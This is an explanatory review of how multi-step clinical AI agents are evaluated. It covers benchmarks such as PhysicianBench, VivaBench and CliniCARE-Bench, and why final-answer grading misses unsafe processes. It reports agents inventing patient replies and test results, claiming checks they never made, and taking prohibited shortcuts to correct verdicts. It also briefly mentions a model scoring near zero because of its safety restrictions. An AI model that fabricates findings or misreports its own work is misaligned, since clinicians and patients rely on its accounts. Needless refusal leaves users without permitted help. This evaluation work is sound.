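# Failures in multi-step clinical AI agents that final-answer checks miss

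## How clinical agents work and what a final-answer check can see

A clinical agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out several steps, such as searches, calculations and orders, to complete a medical task. Unlike a medical chatbot, which answers from the question and what its model learned in training, an agent fetches the information it needs, often from the patient's electronic health record (EHR). This digital chart holds coded data, such as laboratory values and medication orders, alongside free-text notes. Some agents also write to the EHR.

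*Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of healthcare AI systems that plan, remember intermediate results, call outside tools and correct themselves. The literature search covered 2015 to the end of 2025, but 36 of the studies appeared in 2025. Most of the evaluations took place in simulations or laboratories, and they measured efficiency and diagnostic accuracy far more often than safety or patient outcomes.

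A final-answer check is a simple way to grade an agent. The grader compares the last output with a reference answer and ignores everything before it. This works well enough for an exam question, but an agent takes actions before it answers. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that a correct-looking output can hide an unsafe series of actions, and that one early mistake about the patient's identity can spoil every later step.

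### The loop

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes how its agents work. The benchmark has 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and a task takes 27 tool calls on average. A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside function, such as a laboratory-result lookup or a medication order. The model receives the task and the history of the run so far, then makes one or more calls. The harness, which is the software around the model, executes the calls, adds the results to the history and passes everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, reaches the step limit or triggers a safeguard.

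Some of the 14 tools only read the chart, while others write to it, for example by creating a prescription or referral that later readers will see. The agent never receives the whole chart, only the parts it requests. The harness logs every tool call, result and model message in order, and this record is called the trajectory.

A trajectory is good evidence of what an agent did but weaker evidence of why. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* that a model's written explanation may omit the findings that led to its decision. They promote a competing design, an agent that outputs a probability for every option instead of text, but their point holds whichever design is better.

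In this invented example, a woman asks her clinic to renew a blood-pressure tablet. The clinic allows renewal at the latest prescribed dose if a kidney test from the past year is above a set limit and none of her other medicines interacts with the tablet. Her chart has an order for 20 mg from January and another for 10 mg from June, when a specialist cut her dose because she felt dizzy. Her kidney test is fine and nothing interacts, so the right answer is 10 mg.

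A careful agent plans its three checks, then calls up the medication orders and reads both. It looks up the kidney value and runs the interaction checker. It decides that the rule permits renewal, writes an order for 10 mg, and answers that it has renewed the tablet at that dose. Other runs could go differently:

| | Sound process | Unsound process |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer (10 mg)** | The agent reads both orders, makes every check and renews 10 mg. | The agent copies the order at the top of the list, which happens to be the one from June. It checks neither kidneys nor interactions. |
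| **Wrong answer (20 mg)** | The specialist phoned in the June change and nobody entered it. The agent makes every check on the chart it has and renews 20 mg. | The agent opens the January order, looks no further and renews 20 mg. |

A final-answer check can distinguish right answers from wrong ones (the rows), but not a sound process from a flawed one (the columns). The upper right cell, a right answer reached by a flawed process, is the dangerous one because the agent will handle the next request the same way, and the next patient's kidneys may be failing. In the lower left cell, where a sound process led to a wrong answer, a grader who looks only at answers would penalise the agent for a gap in the chart.

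### Five ways past the check

The simplest case is a lucky guess, as in the copied June order. Guesses in medicine can often be right because the patient's history alone reveals a lot. Bao and colleagues recorded their agent's diagnosis at each stage of 546 emergency admissions. It was correct in 59.3% of cases on the history alone, before any examination or test, and in 86.5% after the full work-up. An agent that skipped every test would therefore still have passed a final-answer check in more than half of the cases.

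Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose the agent reads the January order for 20 mg, then opens another patient's kidney result by mistake and halves the dose because that patient's kidneys are weak. The agent arrives at 10 mg, which is the correct dose. If developers fix only one error, the answer becomes wrong and the score drops, so a team that watches only the score would be inclined to undo the fix.

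Sometimes an agent causes harm before it gives its final answer. The agent orders 20 mg, and the pharmacy dispenses it before the agent finds the June note, replaces the order and reports 10 mg. The final answer is correct, but the patient already has the wrong tablets at home. This risk depends on what the agent may do without asking. Baydili and colleagues distinguish drafting an order for a clinician's approval from placing it autonomously, and they want a human check before an irreversible action, while the check can still prevent harm.

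An agent can complete the requested action correctly and still leave an unwanted change in the record. For example, it may renew 10 mg as it should but also cancel another medicine that it mistook for a duplicate, or leave the January order active so that the chart now lists two doses. For part of its grading, PhysicianBench runs code that queries the chart after the run and verifies that the expected order exists. This improves on reading the answer and will catch a missing order, but it will catch a surplus one only if someone has written a test for it.

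The last route is an unsupported claim. The agent renews the right dose and adds that kidney function is normal, although it never opened the laboratory results. The claim may be true, but a clinician who reads it will probably not check the results, and only the trajectory shows that the agent made no laboratory call.

Code can settle whether a call took place, but whether a piece of reasoning was sound needs a judgment. PhysicianBench, one of several proposals to score steps as well as answers, divides its tasks into 670 checkpoints and gives many of the judgment calls to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's work, here against a written rubric with the outcomes pass, partial and fail. Such a judge needs checking against people in turn. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two raters corrected for chance:

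$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The correction can be large. If two raters each pass 90 of 100 runs and agree on 88, chance alone would give agreement on 82, and kappa is only 0.33.

### The arithmetic of long runs

An agent has more chances to make a mistake in a longer run. If it gets each step right with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 98% reliability per step, an agent would complete about 67% of 20-step runs and 58% of 27-step runs without a mistake.

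This popular calculation is misleading, partly because steps are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong chart will go on to misread the medication list, the laboratory values and the notes, so errors cluster in some runs and leave others clean. If each of 20 steps is 98% reliable and we don't know how the errors are correlated, the share of clean runs can be anywhere from 60%, if no run contains more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fall in the same runs.

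Failures also cluster across whole runs. On PhysicianBench, the best model completed 46% of the tasks in a single run and 28% in all three runs. If every task had the same 46% chance of success, the model would have completed about 10% of them three times in a row. Failure on this benchmark seems to depend much more on the task than on chance, so repeating a run is a poor safeguard on the hard tasks.

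A run can also succeed even if some of its steps fail. An agent might mistype a search, get an error message and search again, or it might waste a second looking up an irrelevant test result. The formula counts both as failures and gives them the same weight as a tenfold overdose. For safety, it matters which step failed and whether a later step corrected it, and a per-step average includes neither.

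### From MIMIC-CDM to present agents

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of step-by-step decisions on real charts. Its dataset, MIMIC-CDM, covers 2,400 patients with acute abdominal pain from appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (an inflamed bowel pouch). The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database with the de-identified records of almost 300,000 patients at one Boston hospital. The model received the patient's history and had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging itself before it named a diagnosis and a treatment. Hager and colleagues scored the diagnosis, and also scored the requests and treatments against clinical guidelines.

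These results are now outdated. The models were Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, and two derivatives of it, because the data rules at the time barred sending MIMIC records to outside services such as OpenAI's. Their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when they had to gather the information themselves instead of receiving it all at once. One of them, WizardLM, requested a physical examination for only 63.9% of patients, although every guideline calls for one.

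The study's design remains more useful than its scores because it tests treatment as well as diagnosis. Hager and colleagues scored treatment only for patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly. Even in that group, the models rarely recommended removing part of the colon when diverticulitis had perforated it, and they often omitted antibiotics for appendicitis. Someone checking only the diagnosis would have counted all of these patients as successes.

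Diagnostic accuracy has risen considerably since 2024. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), including Hager, built a larger successor with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, on which the larger models scored 82–88%. The cases, diseases and tools differ from those of 2024, so the difference in scores is only a rough measure of progress. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) went further by letting an agent called MIRA order tests, prescribe drugs and arrange admissions in a simulated EHR. When Bao and colleagues ran a later version of MIRA with three recent models on their 546 admissions, it diagnosed 86.1% to 91.7% correctly. However, half of those admissions were for appendicitis or cholecystitis, and the same agents correctly diagnosed only 37% to 53% of the 21 patients with pneumonia.

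These scores reflect a model and its harness together. To find out what the harness contributes, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, compared plain language models with Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, and OpenManus, its open-source counterpart, which they ran on Meta's Llama-4. The plain models included Llama-4 itself, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3, all from spring 2025 and about a year and a half behind the best current models.

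In much of the test, the system being evaluated played the doctor in simulated consultations, while other language models supplied the patient's replies and the test results. On 214 cases from medical exam questions, Llama-4 alone diagnosed 51.4% correctly and unmodified OpenManus 48.1%. With a prompt that cast it as a physician's assistant and pushed it to use tools, OpenManus reached 60.3%, but the gain over Llama-4 alone was not statistically significant. Token use rose from roughly 15,000 to 169,000 per case, and time per case rose from 32 to 69 seconds. On 862 hard multiple-choice questions, OpenManus clearly beat its base model, 30.3% to 23.2%, but used about a hundred times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 alone scored 28.8% on the same questions, and Manus scored 16.1%.

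The comparison across models is less reliable than the one between OpenManus and Llama-4. GPT-4.1 scored 1.4% on the simulated consultations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its internal safety restrictions, so the score is weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

The study's most telling evidence on process errors is a manual count of the agent's inventions. Reviewers compared the agent's reasoning with the patient records and marked each place where it assumed a reply the patient had never given or made up a value for a test it had never requested. In the exam-based cases, the unmodified OpenManus produced 728 inventions, across 97% of consultations. A filter stopped 532 before the agent treated them as fact when talking to the patient. The other 196 got through, in 149 of the 214 consultations. The customised version with tools did better, with 77 consultations affected.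 The paper's headline figure, that safeguards removed 89.9% of inventions, seems to compare what remained in the customised version with the total from the unmodified one. By the published counts, the share blocked within each version was 73% for the original and 83% for the customised agent.

Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between consultations with and without such inventions. Liu and colleagues suggest that an invented finding may have prompted the agent to gather more information, which then helped. Other possible explanations are that many exam cases are easy to guess from their opening lines, or that about 200 consultations are too few to reveal a moderate effect. Whichever is right, a grader who saw only the accuracy score could not have known that the unmodified agent treated a nonexistent reply or test result as fact in most of its consultations.

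## Hospital stays with an acceptable diagnosis and an unsafe decision on the way

A missed drug or a premature discharge is more directly dangerous than an invented test result, which may do no harm until someone acts on it. A correct final diagnosis can hide all three. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They replayed 300 patient cases in stages, recorded what seven AI systems would have done at each stage, and had clinicians rate a sample of those decisions for potential harm. Depending on the source of the cases, 40% to 76% of runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision.

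### Replaying a hospital stay

The main cases are 96 admissions to the cardiology ward of a teaching hospital in China. To see whether the findings held elsewhere, Chen and colleagues added 96 emergency admissions to a cardiology service from MIMIC-IV and 108 cases from a public benchmark that Choi and Kim (2026) describe in *ASCENT*. The ASCENT cases are practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, which clinicians split into stages and annotated with a sound conclusion for each. All of the MIMIC-IV patients survived, none needed intensive care and none stayed longer than eight days.

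A hospital record mixes test results with the doctors' conclusions, which would reveal the answer. For the Chinese records, Chen and colleagues therefore used a language model to split the text into single events and assign each to the day its information became available. When the day was unclear, they used the latest plausible one, so that a mistake would leave a system with too little information rather than too much. They hid the doctors' assessments, plans and discharge orders.

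The first decision point is admission. Each later day with new results adds another, after the results arrive and before the doctors act on them. At each point the system receives the evidence released so far and its own earlier decisions. It returns a list of possible diagnoses, the tests and treatments it recommends, and where the patient should go next. At the last point it has all the results and gives a final diagnosis.

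The systems make no tool calls in this set-up. The patient's course follows what really happened, whatever the systems recommend, so they get no result for a test the real doctors didn't order.

Five of the systems are single models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma-3-27B, its medical variant MedGemma-27B, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model. The other two are multi-agent systems, one running on GPT-5.6 Sol and one on Gemma. In each, three specialist personas make proposals, a critic lists the proposals' faults, and a lead physician persona decides. Data rules prevented Chen and colleagues from using GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek on the MIMIC-IV records, and they did not audit these models on the ASCENT cases either. The results from those two sources cover only smaller models from 2024 and 2025.

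### What counts as unsafe

Raters broke each decision into its elements, such as a diagnosis, a test, a treatment or a discharge plan, and scored them on two scales. Clinical validity runs from 2 (acceptable) through 1 (suboptimal but defensible) to 0 (unacceptable, because the evidence available at the time cannot justify it). Potential harm runs from 0 (none) to 3 (severe, meaning a credible risk of death or permanent injury), with 2 meaning moderate harm, such as a delayed treatment or an avoidable deterioration.

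Each decision gets the lowest validity score and the highest harm score among its elements. A decision is "unacceptable" if its validity score is 0, and "potentially unsafe" if its harm score is 2 or more. An omission counts only if the missing action was due at that point or the system explicitly declined it. Physicians wrote a rubric for each disease with suggested harm levels. For chronic coronary artery disease, discharging a patient whose heart may still not be getting enough blood rates a 2 or 3, while a late review of preventive drugs usually rates a 0 or 1.

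The two labels can come apart. A pointless but harmless blood test may be unacceptable, and a reasonable treatment may carry a moderate risk.

A run counts as unsafe if any decision before the last decision point is unsafe, so longer stays have more chances to fail. This definition also leaves out the treatment and discharge plan made at the last point, so a run with a dangerous plan could still count as safe.

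### How often a good diagnosis hid an unsafe decision

The shares below apply to runs with an acceptable final diagnosis, with 95% intervals in brackets. They rest on the clinicians' ratings.

| | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points per case | 4.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Runs with a potentially unsafe decision | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) |
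| Runs with an unacceptable decision | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

In the Chinese cohort, 78.6% of all runs reached an acceptable diagnosis. About 43 of every 100 runs did so but included an unsafe decision, which a final-answer check would have missed. About 11% of the runs with an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused severe harm.

The diagnosis was easy to get right in that cohort. In 79 of the 96 cases, the admission note included the referring outpatient doctor's diagnosis. In 87% of the decisions before the last one, the system's working diagnosis already matched the documented final diagnosis. Checking the diagnosis therefore tested little, but the system still had to choose the drugs, tests and discharge date.

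Comparisons between the sources need care because the systems and the stays differ. For the three single models tested in all the sources, the share of unsafe runs in the Chinese cohort was 63.6%, closer to the MIMIC-IV figure. Length also affects the share, which fell from 55.2% to 40.5% when Chen and colleagues counted only the first two decisions of each Chinese stay.

A decision rated "potentially unsafe" may not be a mistake. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner accepts some risk of bleeding, and a reviewer might rate that sound decision as potentially harmful. At least 30 of the 55 percentage points come from runs in which the clinicians found every decision acceptable or at least defensible. The language model that rated all the runs found an unsafe decision in 43.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's correctly diagnosed stays, but in 6.7% when counting only harm from elements it also called unacceptable.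 The 24.8% is therefore the better estimate of outright mistakes, and the 55.2% also includes risks that a good doctor might take. Chen and colleagues report no ratings of the real doctors' decisions, so neither figure can be compared with a human rate.

The study's main limitation is that no system treated a patient. The raters worked from records and judged what could foreseeably happen if someone followed the advice. On a real ward, a nurse or pharmacist might stop some of the bad decisions, and any that got through would change the patient's later course, so the rates don't show how many patients would be injured.

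### Rankings, timing and omissions

Diagnostic accuracy was an imperfect guide to safe decisions. The next table shows the model judge's ratings for the Chinese cohort. These ratings are harsher than the clinicians' but cover every run. The last two columns include only runs with an acceptable diagnosis.

| System | Acceptable diagnosis | Potentially unsafe decision | Unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
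| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.4% | 91.4% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.7% | 73.0% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.0% | 90.4% | 63.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 54.7% | 100.0% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is best on every measure and HuatuoGPT is worst. Gemma beats DeepSeek on diagnosis but makes unacceptable decisions far more often. Chance could explain their small difference in diagnosis, but it is very unlikely to explain the 30-point gap in unacceptable decisions. The clinicians' ratings also rank Gemma above DeepSeek on diagnosis and below it on decisions. They put GPT-5.6 Sol at 91.6% for diagnosis and 35.2% for unsafe decisions, although these single-system figures assume that the judge's labels mean the same thing for each system.

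A side experiment shows that the diagnosis score can barely change when decisions get much worse. Chen and colleagues gave the five single models all the objective results of the stay at every decision point, including results from later days. By the model judge's ratings, the share of runs with an acceptable diagnosis went from 77.4% to 77.8%. The share with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%. In about half of the decisions before the last one, the models relied on results that did not exist yet. An evaluator who provides the complete chart can still measure diagnosis, but not whether the decisions would have made sense when they were made.

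Decisions became somewhat riskier as the stay went on. The clinicians rated 23% of decisions at admission as potentially unsafe, 28% in the middle of the stay and 29% at the last point before the final decision. The rise is small, and Chen and colleagues give no intervals for these shares. The share in the model judge's ratings rose more steeply, from 46% to 61%.

The systems failed mostly by omission. Omitted urgent actions made up 42% of the failures that clinicians identified in the Chinese cohort, and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) made up 15%. Some omissions may reflect the format, because each system had to fit its plan into a short structured answer and could leave a treatment implicit.

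### Following an agent through an oral exam

Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published transcripts that show such errors step by step. Their benchmark, VivaBench, simulates a viva voce, or oral exam, in which an automated examiner reveals findings only when the model requests them. The model questions and examines the patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. Once it orders a test, it can no longer question or examine the patient.

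In one case, a 28-year-old man has sudden, severe pain in the upper abdomen. The agent learns that the pain spreads to his back, then examines his abdomen and finds tenderness. Its provisional diagnosis is acute pancreatitis, with a confidence of 0.7, followed by a peptic ulcer at 0.2. It writes that he needs blood tests and an ultrasound to look for gallstones, but orders only the blood tests. These show very high pancreatic enzymes, and without ordering further tests, the agent gives a final diagnosis of acute pancreatitis with a confidence of 1.0.

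The patient did have pancreatitis, but an ulcer had caused it by blocking the duct's outlet into the bowel. A grader who accepts "acute pancreatitis" would pass this run, even though the agent dropped the ulcer from its list without testing for it. Chiu and colleagues point out that a routine test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes many ulcers, could have revealed the cause. The agent also never ordered the ultrasound it had just called for.

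A second case involves a 63-year-old man whose face had drooped three hours earlier and whose blood pressure is 212/123. The examiner reports a symmetrical face, normal coordination and reduced feeling in the left arm and leg. The agent's next summary lists left facial paralysis, poor coordination on the left, a severe headache and normal feeling in the limbs. Nobody had mentioned a headache, and the examination had contradicted the rest. The agent correctly suspects a brainstem stroke from this inaccurate summary, again with a confidence of 0.7.

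It calls a CT scan urgent and an MRI ideal, then orders only the CT. The scan shows no fresh stroke. After some blood tests, the agent changes its diagnosis to a transient ischaemic attack, in which the blood supply fails briefly without lasting damage. The man had in fact had a brainstem stroke. CT detects only about 41% of strokes in that part of the brain, so a clear scan is weak evidence against one. If 0.7 is read as a probability and the CT never gives a false alarm, the chance of a stroke after a clear scan is

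$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.59}{0.7 \times 0.59 + 0.3} \approx 0.58$$

and stroke should have remained the leading diagnosis. A final-answer check would mark this run wrong. Only the transcript shows that the agent had the right diagnosis earlier, that it reached it partly from false findings, and that it gave it up because of a weak test.

Chiu and colleagues also had a language model sort the failed runs by cause. It assigned 348 (47%) to inappropriate hypotheses, 291 (39%) to premature closure, 90 (12%) to inadequate investigation and 9 (1%) to errors in diagnostic codes. These counts are rough, because the paper still has the placeholder "X cases" where the number of sorted runs belongs and gives no comparison of the labels with a clinician's. The six models date from the first half of 2025.

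Premature closure makes up a much larger share of the faults here than in the Chinese cohort, and missing actions a smaller share. The tasks can explain much of this, because a VivaBench candidate never treats or discharges anyone and so cannot forget an urgent drug. The faults sorted here also came from failed runs, while the clinicians in the hospital study also labelled faults in stays with a correct diagnosis. A benchmark that ends with the diagnosis will mostly reveal faults in diagnostic reasoning, even if the same model would make more dangerous mistakes in treatment.

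VivaBench's accuracy score for interactive cases includes a check on the process, because a diagnosis counts only if the agent ordered at least one relevant test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 35% for exact diagnosis on these cases, against 69% when it received all the information at once. The 69% score had no such condition, so part of the gap comes from the scoring rule.

### Whose standard

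The hospital study's reference standard has three layers. The model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, rated every decision in all 1,289 runs. Clinicians then rated 300 complete runs with 1,372 decisions. For each run, three clinicians from a pool of ten scored every decision independently, and the median became the reference label. If two harm scores were at least two levels apart, if validity scores ranged from 0 to 2, or if someone disputed a critical treatment or discharge, one of three senior physicians set the label instead. This happened for 23% of the decisions.

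The sample deliberately contained more runs that the judge had flagged, so Chen and colleagues weighted each run to restore the balance. The estimated share of unsafe runs is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_j w_j E_j U_j}{\sum_j w_j E_j}$$

where $E_j$ is 1 if run $j$ ended in an acceptable diagnosis, $U_j$ is 1 if it contained an unsafe decision, and the weight $w_j$ is the number of runs that it represents.

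The weights correct for the judge's mistakes but not for disagreement among the clinicians. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which is like Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two raters, was 0.63 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Their agreement, on a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.16 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable, which is close to chance. Another panel might have produced quite different rates, and the published intervals do not account for this.

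The panel was also not fully independent. The three senior physicians are co-authors who helped define the criteria. The ten annotators have "clinical backgrounds", which may not mean they are practising doctors, although the paper calls the result a physician reference standard. Everyone who rated the decisions knew the patient's final diagnosis. The instructions warned the model judge against hindsight, but with no blinded group for comparison, the size of any hindsight effect is unknown.

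The model judge was far more severe than the clinicians. Across all sources, it rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the reference standard, and kappa between the two was 0.21. On the judge's ratings alone, the headline figure for the Chinese cohort would have been about 77% instead of 55%. The results also varied between model judges. On a sample of runs by the open models, the main judge found an unsafe decision in about 97% of the correctly diagnosed stays, GPT-6.1 Sol in 74.5% and GLM-4.7-Flash in 60.0%. All these standards support the finding that stays with a correct diagnosis often include a questionable decision, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the rater.

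### What corrections repaired and what they broke

A supervising doctor could step in if an agent goes wrong halfway through a stay. Chen and colleagues tested this by stopping runs at the first decision that the judge had flagged as a serious error. The same system then continued from that point in four versions. One got no feedback. Another was told only that its decision "was not accepted" and that it should reconsider. The other two got a full correction that gave the problem, the right action and the reason, one as a structured form and the other as prose. Clinicians rated 150 such events without knowing which version was which.

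| | No feedback | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next decision point | 24.0% | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two decision points | 16.0% | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Telling the system only that its decision was rejected led to hardly more repairs than giving no feedback. The full correction worked about as well in prose as in a form, so its content made the difference. But the correction named the right action, so the system could succeed by copying it, which makes the result less impressive.

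Only 39.6% of the structured corrections led to a safe recovery, meaning the error disappeared, the next decision was at least defensible, and no new unsafe problem arose within two decision points. In another 21.4% of events, the system repaired the error but then made a new unsafe decision.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the advice becomes outdated. A correction that fits Monday's results may not fit Tuesday's, but the system keeps following it. As evidence, they report that claims unsupported by the new evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. By these figures, such claims account for roughly a third of the difference in new harm between the two, so most of it needs another explanation, possibly that a fuller plan contains more that can go wrong.

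Faulty corrections may also have played a part. A language model wrote them, and the clinicians considered 72% of them clinically valid and 9% a source of new risk. The clinicians confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 events, so many corrections addressed something they did not consider a clear mistake. Among the 84 confirmed errors, the repair rate was still 54 percentage points higher after structured corrections than after bare rejections, and the rate of new unsafe problems was still 11 points higher. A doctor who corrects an agent would need to check its plan again when the next results arrive.

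## Chart audits with a correct verdict reached by a prohibited shortcut

A chart audit is easier to grade than those hospital stays, where clinicians had to judge what a sensible doctor would have done at each decision and often disagreed. The auditor looks back at a finished admission and answers one narrow question, such as whether the staff followed a sepsis protocol. Clinicians can therefore write down in advance what evidence the answer needs and which shortcuts they won't accept. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 25 kinds of question. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, and the others work at universities including Stanford and Vanderbilt. They ran 16 systems on 750 cases, and by their published rates roughly one correct verdict in seven involved a prohibited step.

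Each of the benchmark's 25 scenarios is a question with written criteria, applied to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV. The agent works on one patient at a time. It can look up laboratory results, notes, drugs, scans and orders, and run calculations. It can also search the policy corpus, a library of guidelines and quality rules, but has to work out which document applies. The software logs every tool call and result, and web search is off.

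Ten of the systems run a company's models on that company's own harness (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI). The other six run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the open-source harness opencode.

The agent must give one of four verdicts, which are Yes, No, and two kinds of abstention. The abstentions are "Indeterminate: Lack of Data", for when the chart lacks evidence that would settle the question, and "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous", for when the evidence supports more than one reading.

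### Four verdicts on one kidney question

One scenario asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The agent checks creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. It first needs a baseline, which is the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission or, failing that, the value at admission. If neither exists but the chart documents chronic kidney disease, the agent estimates a baseline with a standard formula. A rise counts if any value in the 48 hours after the scan is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline.

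Suppose a patient's baseline is 0.9 mg/dL. These invented results would lead to four different verdicts:

| Creatinine after the scan | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, then 1.3 | Yes | The second value is 0.4 above the baseline. |
| 1.0, then 1.1 | No | There are two values, and neither is high enough. |
| 1.0 only | Lack of Data | The staff may have missed the peak. |
| 1.0, then 1.3, in a patient on long-term dialysis | Medically Ambiguous | The dialysis machine clears creatinine, so the values don't reflect the patient's kidneys. |

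The agent can answer "Yes" from one high value but needs at least two values to answer "No". It should answer "Lack of Data" if it can't determine when the scan took place, and "Medically Ambiguous" if the earlier values fluctuate too much to give a baseline.

These criteria are unusually explicit, but they still have weaknesses. A patient with stage 4 chronic kidney disease, no dialysis and two steady values fits none of the four verdicts, because the rule for No excludes stage 4 and the other rules don't cover this case. The baseline can also be months old, so a patient who arrived with a creatinine of 1.6 and improved to 1.3 after the scan would count as a Yes, even though the injury came before the scan.

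The contestants see only the question, not the full criteria. The CT question explains how to set the baseline and names the guideline to apply, but it doesn't mention that a No needs two values.

### Required and prohibited steps

Clinicians also wrote a rubric for each scenario, with four to nine required steps and three to eight prohibited ones, each weighted 1 or 2. Prohibited steps include inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone, treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure, and claiming a cause that the chart doesn't support. An LLM judge reads the agent's final report and trajectory and decides which steps the agent took. If the report describes a check that the trajectory doesn't show, the judge relies on the trajectory.

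The process score for run $i$ is

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_m w_m z_{im}}{\sum_{m:\,w_m>0} w_m}\right)$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of step $m$, positive for required steps and negative for prohibited ones, and $z_{im}$ is 1 if the agent took the step and 0 if it didn't. The agent earns points for required steps and loses points for prohibited ones, and the total is divided by the most it could have earned.

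Defect-free accuracy combines the process with the verdict:

$$A_{\text{defect-free}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\,(1-\tau_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the agent's verdict, $y_i$ is the reference verdict, and $\tau_i$ is 1 if the agent took any prohibited step. $N$ counts the runs that produced a readable report.

In an invented run on the CT question, a doctor orders the scan at 8 a.m., but the scanner isn't free until 4 p.m. The patient's baseline is 0.9 mg/dL, and the next morning the creatinine is 1.4. The agent counts the 48 hours from the order and answers Yes, which is correct. With an equally invented rubric, the judge would grade it like this:

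| Step | Weight | Did the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the baseline by the stated rule | 2 | Yes |
| List every creatinine value in the window | 2 | Yes |
| Check whether the patient is on dialysis | 2 | No |
| Cite the decisive record | 1 | Yes |
| Treat the order time as the scan time | −2 | Yes |
| Blame the scan for the injury | −1 | No |
| Infer the injury from a diagnosis code alone | −2 | No |

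The agent earned 5 of the 7 points of required weight and lost 2 for the prohibited step, so its process score is $(5-2)/7 = 3/7$, or about 0.43. Its verdict receives full credit under ordinary accuracy but none under defect-free accuracy. The shortcut didn't change the verdict here because the high value lies within 48 hours of both the order and the scan. If creatinine had peaked 50 hours after the order, which would have been 42 hours after the scan, the agent would have ignored that value and might have answered No.

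A single prohibited step with a weight of 1 cancels an agent's credit for defect-free accuracy, but skipping required steps does not. An agent that gives the right verdict without taking any required or prohibited steps gets full defect-free credit despite a process score of zero. The measure therefore shows how often agents avoided the listed shortcuts, but not whether they investigated properly.

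### How far the scores fell

Verdict accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. When Chatrath and colleagues excluded correct verdicts that involved a prohibited step, every system's accuracy fell by between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points. The table shows seven of the 16 systems.

| System | Correct verdict | Correct and defect-free | Mean process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 78.6% |
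| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 56.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 65.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop from verdict accuracy to defect-free accuracy. It trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by half a point on the first measure and by almost ten points on the second. About one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited step, compared with one in 16 for GPT-5.5.

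Gemini 3.1 Pro also searched the least, consulting on average 69% of the record sources a scenario required, while the other systems consulted 81% to 90%. This may explain its low process score, but incomplete searching can't be the only cause of shortcuts, because Google's two smaller Flash models consulted 86% of the required sources and still lost 12 and 14 points.

More tool calls didn't guarantee better work either. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, another small OpenAI model, had almost the same accuracy and cost per run. GPT-5.4-mini made more than twice as many tool calls, but its process score was 10 points lower. Chatrath and colleagues report these measures separately, partly because of the "optimization paradox", a finding from multi-agent systems that combining better components doesn't reliably make the whole system more accurate.

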